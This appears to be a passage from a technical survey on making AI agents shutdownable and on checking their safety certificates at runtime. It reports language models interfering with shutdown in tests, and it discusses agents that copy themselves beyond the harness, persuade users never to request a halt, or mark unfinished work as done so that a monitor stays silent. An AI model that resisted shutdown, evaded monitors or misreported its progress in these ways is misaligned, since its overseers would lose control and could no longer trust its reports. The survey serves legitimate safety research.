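If a repair program outside the agent's reach restores a broken halt with probability 0.1 per step, the agent halts with probability 1. To prove this, let V be 4.4 while a request is pending and the halt works, 14.4 while a request is pending and the halt is broken, and 0 after the agent halts. The average next value is 0.74 × 4.4 + 0.01 × 14.4 = 3.4 if the halt works, and 0.9 × 14.4 + 0.1 × 4.4 = 13.4 if it is broken. V falls by 1 on average in both cases, which proves the claim and also shows that a request made while the halt works takes 4.4 steps on average. Soares and colleagues would assign the repair to the agent, because their general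 description of corrigibility includes repairing broken safety measures, or at least reporting them.

These calculations start when the user requests a halt, but an agent that can send messages might persuade its user never to request one. The proof that the agent halts after every request would still be correct. A cap on turns works without a request, so persuasion could weaken it only if the user can raise the cap.

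Soares and colleagues object to relying on barriers alone. They think it is unwise to build a system that would resist its makers if it could, because a sufficiently capable agent might get around limits that seemed secure.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi tries to make obedience outweigh everything else in the agent's goal. His agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, in decreasing order of weight:

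- waiting for a person's approval before acting;
- keeping the off switch working;
- telling the truth;
- avoiding actions that are hard to reverse;
- doing the task.

For example, let the weights be 100, 40, 10, 5 and 1, and let the task reward lie between −1 and 1. The first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting without approval lowers the total by 200 points. The other four scores can offset at most 40 + 20 + 5 + 2 = 67 of those points. The agent therefore waits even for a person who often decides badly, unlike the robot in the original off-switch game. For a one-step game, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. The drawback is that someone has to approve every action.

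He extends the result to many rounds, to sub-agents that inherit the five scores, and to scores that the agent has learned only approximately, but the conditions exclude almost any agent that plans ahead. A safety score must now outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds. The theorem requires the smallest safety margin, which is at most the fourth weight α₄, to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task reward, and γ is the discount factor. Since the weights are in decreasing order, M is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore implies 1 > 8γ/(1 − γ), so γ is below 1/9 and a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1/81 of its size.

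For T rounds, the bound on the probability of a violation also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this factor is more than a billion, so the bound is useful only if the errors in the learned scores are smaller than about a billionth of the safety margins.

Another part of the theorem uses a supermartingale. A meter between 0 and 1 measures how much control people have lost, and it must not rise on average as long as the agent commits no violation. Nayebi's bound is very weak because it allows the meter to change by as much as 1 per round. If the meter starts at 0.05, this bound limits the probability that the meter passes 0.5 within 100 rounds to 99.9%. The upper-bound rule for non-negative functions, from an earlier section, limits the probability that the meter ever passes 0.5 to 10%, provided the meter never rises on average.

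### Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that may have almost any preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. In the paper, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Suppose an agent is writing a speech and has a 60% chance of being shut down early. The speech scores 4 if the shutdown is early and 9 otherwise. The agent can spend effort to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the speech then scores 3 if the shutdown is early and 8 otherwise. Interfering raises the average score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximizes its average score interferes. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each running time, and it does not interfere because 4 is better than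 3 and 9 is better than 8.

Thornley proves that neutral agents never resist shutdown if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for each possible running time and better for at least one. The proof assumes that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, and that it never picks an option when it prefers another available one. Thornley expects capable agents to meet both conditions.

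Resisting shutdown takes no extra effort or resources if it is a by-product of the agent's work. For example, an agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes having several separate ways of shutting the agent down. The cost condition can also fail if staying on after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful, and so likely to achieve more. Thornley argues that such an agent would put very little effort into resisting, since succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

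Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to be neutral by lowering the reward for choosing the same running time too often. The agent faces the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices. On attempt i, its reward is multiplied by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where k is the number of available running times, a is how often the agent has already chosen the present one, and λ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose there are two running times, and the agent has picked the long one on three of its first four attempts. On the fifth, another long run earns 0.9 times the usual reward and a short run earns about 1.11 times. The formula also divides each reward by the best one possible in that running time, so a long run earns no more merely for being long. Since the agent can't remember its choices, its best policy is to pick a running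 time at random, with equal probabilities, and then do as well as possible in the time available.

The researchers trained two small language models on questions with certain outcomes, such as whether to finish a memo now or request more time. They then tested the models on new questions of that type and on questions like the one about the speech, which the training had not included. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these averages:

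| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Probability of interfering with shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which interfering is the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The last two rows show that the rate of interference depends heavily on decoding. After training, software that always takes the most likely answer would interfere on fewer than 1% of the questions, but software that samples from all the answers would interfere on 23% to 30%. An agent with ten independent chances to interfere, at 30% each, would pass up all of them about 3% of the time. Thornley's proof concerns agents that never interfere when interfering has a downside, so it doesn't yet apply to these models. Llama also became less likely to influence its shutdown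 when doing so would have improved the result for every running time, so training may have partly made it less likely to give that type of answer in general.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If a memo scores 7 after a short run and 10 after a long one, a neutral agent that picks between them at random averages 8.5, and the loss grows without limit as long runs become more valuable. In simple grid games, agents trained to be neutral did 11% to 18% better on new grids than ordinary agents, but only relative to the best result possible in the running time they had chosen. Thornley answers that a capable agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, so it treats the chances of shutdown as fixed instead of picking a running time at random. It then works as well as it can, which may include making long-term investments. In the speech example, a neutral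 agent still scores 6.0 instead of 6.5, but it could gain that half point only by interfering with shutdown.

### Assumptions, copies and unfinished work

A proof with a worst-case scheduler requires no assumptions about the model's goals, but the program must list every way the agent can affect the halt. Nayebi's and Thornley's designs let the agent reach the switch and rely on training to give it the right preferences, which must persist in new situations. Thornley's requirement is easier to meet because it allows the agent's other goals to be bad. Neither design protects against an attacker who overwrites the agent's preferences, and Nayebi's undecidability result shows that no algorithm can detect every such case.

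Training can still make halting more likely when the agent can affect the switch. In the tampering example, lowering the chance of losing the halt from 0.01 to 0.001 per step raises the halting probability from 96% to 99.6%. This result applies to one trained model and depends on the estimate of 0.001 being accurate.

Copies are a problem for both approaches. If an agent has started a copy on a computer that the harness doesn't control, the original can halt as proved while the copy keeps running. Nayebi's theorem assumes that sub-agents inherit the five scores. Thornley argues that exact copies of a neutral agent are neutral too, and that creating a capable agent without this property would probably take a training process that people could notice. But an agent with access to other companies' models could hand its work to one of them without any training.

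Side effects can also outlast a halt. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is putting up a building when someone presses the shutdown button. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down everything it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. A software agent might leave behind a half-converted database or a payment scheduled for the next morning. Nayebi's fourth score discourages irreversible actions in advance, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do with unfinished work before it counts as halted. If halting means only that the loop has exited, which is the easiest definition to prove, the scheduled payment would still go through.

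## Checking a certificate against the deployed system, 2025 to 2026

A certificate proves something about a mathematical model. For an ordinary probabilistic program the model is exact, because the program's text includes every probability, but an agent has no such text. If the toy agent closes a subtask with probability 0.6, V = n proves that it takes at most 50 passes on average when it starts with ten subtasks. But someone has to measure that 0.6, which varies from task to task and may change when a company updates the AI model behind the agent. Roboticists have the same problem with controllers they design in simulators, and call it the sim-to-real gap.

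Reading the certificate alone doesn't reveal the gap, because V = n is the same function at p = 0.6 and at p = 0.4, where the agent usually runs forever. In *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) points out that a certificate is a function that assigns one number to each state, while the supermartingale in the proof is a random process. The function is only "one input among four" needed to define that process. The other three are the dynamics (how the state moves), the information available at each moment, and a rule for when to stop.

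After the toy agent empties its list and halts, the user may assign ten new subtasks, which raises V from 0 to 10. V is therefore a supermartingale only if the proof stops tracking it when the agent halts. The same function can have several valid stopping rules. In Neustroev's example, a robot has to reach a target without entering an unsafe region, where V is at least β. The proof may stop tracking V when the robot enters that region, or earlier, when V first reaches β.

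The expected change in V also depends on what is known about the task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with p = 0.8, and half are hard, with p = 0.4. On the first pass of a random task, the agent closes a subtask with probability 0.6, so V falls by 0.2 on average. Someone who knows that the task is hard expects V to rise by 0.2 instead. Assuming p = 0.6 on every pass, regardless of earlier results, leads to the false conclusion that the agent always halts. With ten subtasks, it halts only about 51% of the time, because it almost never finishes a hard task.

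### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

One response is to measure the probabilities, as *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does with a Markov chain learned from an agent's recorded runs. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A person first chooses yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state of the chain.

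The software then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In the example, it recorded 184 moves from the state where the agent is in the kitchen with the stove off. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of these, so the estimated probability is about 17%. The software also adds 1 to the count of every transition that the domain allows, so that unobserved ones don't get probability zero. A model checker then uses the finished chain to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe, starting from its current state. If this is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

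The 15.84-second warning mentioned earlier was the longest in seven driving scenarios at θ = 0.3, the setting with no false alarms. In three of the others, the warning came less than a second before the violation. Raising θ to 0.7 gave warnings of up to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The driving software contained no language model. The household agent did (GPT-4o-mini), and there Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report these averages:

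| Response to a predicted violation | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent seems much better than stopping it, at least for this agent. The warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks.

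Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also calculate how many runs the chain needs for its predicted probability of staying safe to be within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. The household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016, but those figures come from a weaker method that treats unobserved transitions as impossible. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so this guarantee doesn't cover the chains that produced the results above. With 30 runs, an event that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never appearing.

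Recording more runs doesn't help if the states omit something important. Suppose that a tool the agent needs is broken in 20% of runs, and the agent then never halts. In the other runs, it halts with probability 0.25 on each pass. Someone records many runs, cuts them off after 20 passes, and fits a chain with a single state for "running". The broken runs contribute many passes and no halts, so the chain's estimated halting probability is about 0.11 per pass. In this chain, every run eventually halts, after nine passes on average, and a million runs would give the same result. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their error bound doesn't cover this kind of mistake. The bound assumes the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the present state. That assumption fails here because the state doesn't record whether the tool is broken.

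Dantas and colleagues assume that their four-stage loop has the Markov property. They justify this partly by claiming that each step of a language model's reasoning depends only on the step before. This is false for a transformer, which can use all the text in its context.

The assumption can be tested, however. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to an agent's runs, then checks whether using the previous state along with the current one would improve the predictions. It also compares the predicted distribution of finishing times with the real one. This second check would detect the broken tool, because 55% of the real runs halt within four passes, while the chain predicts 38%. On seven controlled test systems, the paper fitted chains to half of the runs and tested them on the rest. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was always within 5.3 percentage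 points of the actual share. The method has not yet been tested on raw runs from established agent benchmarks, which are probably messier.

### Betting against a certificate

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, avoid learning a model of the system. They test only the condition that the proof needs, that V falls by at least ε on average, and they do so while the deployed system runs. A single rise in V is no evidence against the certificate, since at p = 0.6 the toy agent's list grows on 40% of passes. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence by betting imaginary money that V will fall too slowly. It starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats these steps:

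1. Before the next pass, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only what has happened so far.
2. After the pass, compute D = V(next) − V(now) + ε. If the certificate is valid, D is at most 0 on average.
3. Divide D by a number B, fixed before the pass and large enough that the score W = D/B can't be below −1.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λW.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For δ = 5%, the alarm sounds at 20.

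For the toy agent, ε is 0.2, so D is −0.8 when the agent closes a subtask and 1.2 when it adds one. With B = 0.8, the scores are −1 and 1.5. At p = 0.6, the average score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, so no choice of stakes makes money on average. If an update lowers p to 0.5, the average score rises to 0.25, and the monitor's wealth grows if its stakes are sensible.

The limit on false alarms comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Let M be the present wealth. If the certificate is valid, the average wealth after the next pass, given the history, is M · (1 + λ · E[W]), which is at most M. The wealth also can't go below zero, because W is at least −1 and λ is at most 1. So the wealth is itself a non-negative supermartingale, and the rest of the argument is short:

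1. Freeze the wealth as soon as it reaches 1/δ. The frozen wealth still never rises on average, so its average after N passes is at most 1.
2. Let a be the probability of an alarm within N passes. These runs contribute at least a/δ to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So a/δ ≤ 1, which means a ≤ δ.
3. This holds for every N, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

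If the certificate is valid at first and fails later, the probability of an alarm before the failure is still at most δ. To prove this, Giacobbe and colleagues apply the same argument to a second copy of the wealth, which they freeze just before the first pass that violates the condition.

An ordinary significance test exceeds its stated false-alarm rate if someone repeats it after every observation. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on a related problem, detecting whether a language model that grades other models' answers has changed its standards. On data with no change, a standard test repeated at the 5% level raised false alarms in 67% of streams on one dataset and 75% on the other. A sequential test whose false-alarm limit holds however many times it is repeated did so in 3%.

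### A robot on a hill

In the running example of Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once the distance is 1 or less. Each step moves it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 farther away with probability 1/4. If V is the distance, V falls by 0.0075 − 0.0025 = 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot eventually stops.

The real terrain has a hill between distances 7 and 3, steepest at 5. At distance x, the hill adds a · (1 − |x − 5|/2) to the probability of slipping, where a measures how steep the hill is. At a = 0.25, the robot slips on half its steps at the steepest point and makes no progress there on average. At a = 0.75, it slips on every step there, so it can never get past.

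D is 0.015 after a slip and −0.005 after a forward step. With B = 0.02, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25. If the monitor stakes 0.4, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. On flat ground, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1. At the steepest point, with a = 0.25, the average is 1.1, and about 38 such steps would raise the wealth from 1 to 20.

Timing the bets is difficult because the robot spends about 600 steps on flat ground, where the average score is zero, before it reaches the hill. A monitor that bases its stake on all past scores equally responds slowly to the change. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried giving more weight to recent scores, or to scores from nearby states. The monitor can divide its wealth among several such strategies and keep some in reserve for later bets. The limit on false alarms holds for any stakes chosen in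 advance, so these choices do not affect it. In their reported hill results, the monitor with equal weights took a median of 588 steps from the start of the hill to raise an alarm, and the best monitor that gave more weight to nearby states took 447.

Favoring nearby states made a much larger difference in simulations of a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a standard control problem. This table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm at δ = 5%:

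| Change to the system | Steps that violate the condition | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, nearby states favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building: heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks: bursts of water on 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks: bursts of water on 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 34 |
| Control problem: controller 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 16 |
| Control problem: controller 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 |

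In the building, V fell fast enough on average over the whole run, and the condition failed only at certain temperatures, so a monitor that pools all temperatures can't detect the failure. The method performed less well on neural certificates from Badings and colleagues. When the test required only that V not rise on average, the best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs with a disturbance. That figure is hard to interpret because Giacobbe and colleagues had slowed the systems down to get longer runs, and nobody had verified that the certificates were valid for the slower versions.

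### What silence means

The guarantee limits only false alarms. A monitor that never bets also raises no false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is evidence that the certificate is valid only if the monitor had a good chance of detecting a violation. In the fourth row of the table, the condition failed at every step, and most runs still ended without an alarm. A monitor also provides no information about states that the system hasn't visited.

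Small violations take a long time to detect. With the best stake, the monitor for the toy agent needs roughly 37 passes to reach a wealth of 20 if p has dropped to 0.4, 147 passes if it has dropped to 0.5, and 580 if it has dropped to 0.55. At p = 0.5, about 41% of runs that start with ten subtasks end before pass 147, so it makes sense to carry the wealth over from one task to the next. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a general bound on detection time that is proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the average score during the violation, so halving the size of the violation quadruples the bound.

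An agent can set off an alarm and still halt. At p = 0.55 the list shrinks by 0.1 per pass on average, so the agent halts with probability 1, and only the claimed average of 50 passes is wrong.

The method can provide evidence about requirements that ordinary monitors can't check, such as the requirement that a halt eventually follows every stop request. In the certificate from the section on stop requests, V is 4 while a request is pending and should fall by 1 per step on average. With B = 3, the score is −1 if the tool call ends and 1/3 if it continues. If the call hangs and the monitor stakes half its wealth at each step, the wealth grows by a sixth per step and passes 20 after 20 steps. If the call ended with probability 0.25 per step, as the proof assumes, it would have only a 0.3% chance of lasting that long.

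### What a language-model agent would need

Giacobbe and colleagues tested no language-model agents, and applying their method to one requires a harness that can measure V. The harness can easily count the open items on an agent's to-do list, but the model writes the list. If the agent ticks off work it hasn't done, V still falls as expected and the monitor raises no alarm. Having a second model estimate the remaining work avoids this, but that model's standards may shift, which is the problem *Who Drifted* addresses. Checking a certificate that counts the turns left requires no statistics, because V must fall by 1 on every pass and the harness can detect immediately if it doesn't.

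Setting the monitor's B also requires a limit on how far V can fall in one pass. If the agent might close its whole list at once, B has to be about as large as the list. With 100 open subtasks, each ordinary pass then produces a tiny score, and detecting a drop to p = 0.5 takes about 1,500 passes instead of 147. Large rises in V do not break the false-alarm limit, but the proven bound on detection time requires scores of at most 1.

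The hardest requirement is a state that captures the history. In the earlier example of an agent with easy and hard tasks, the monitor will probably raise an alarm after a few dozen passes on a hard task. The alarm is correct, because the guarantee refers to averages given everything the monitor has observed, and given the history of this run, V is rising on average. It is also useful, since the agent will probably never finish. Someone who treated p = 0.6 as the agent's true success rate would call the alarm false, and would see a false alarm rate far above 5%.

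### Tests already in use on agent runs

Researchers already apply similar tests to language-model agents, but to judge whether a run will succeed, not whether a certificate holds. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts from a verifier, a model that scores an agent's run after each step. It takes a set of runs with known outcomes and uses some of them to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. A high ratio suggests that the run will fail.

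The ratio is an estimate. If it were exact, its average in successful runs would stay at 1, and Ville's inequality would give the alarm threshold directly. In the main comparison, a variant of Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on two of the three datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using the highest ratio reached in each of a separate group of successful runs. With their settings, a 5% false-alarm limit requires at least 116 of these runs.

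On a question-answering dataset, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of the successful ones. The verifier's raw scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, which seems worthwhile only if tokens are very expensive.

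A simpler method, described in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), may do about as well. It raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold, which is also set using labeled runs. On mathematics problems, E-valuator caught more of the wrong answers, but the fixed threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors detected nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another dataset with a general-purpose verifier.

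Both methods assume that new runs resemble the labeled ones, so after a model update, someone has to collect and label new runs before the false-alarm limit is valid again. The betting monitor for V = n needs no labeled runs, and its threshold of 20 stays the same after the update. But it requires a certificate to test.
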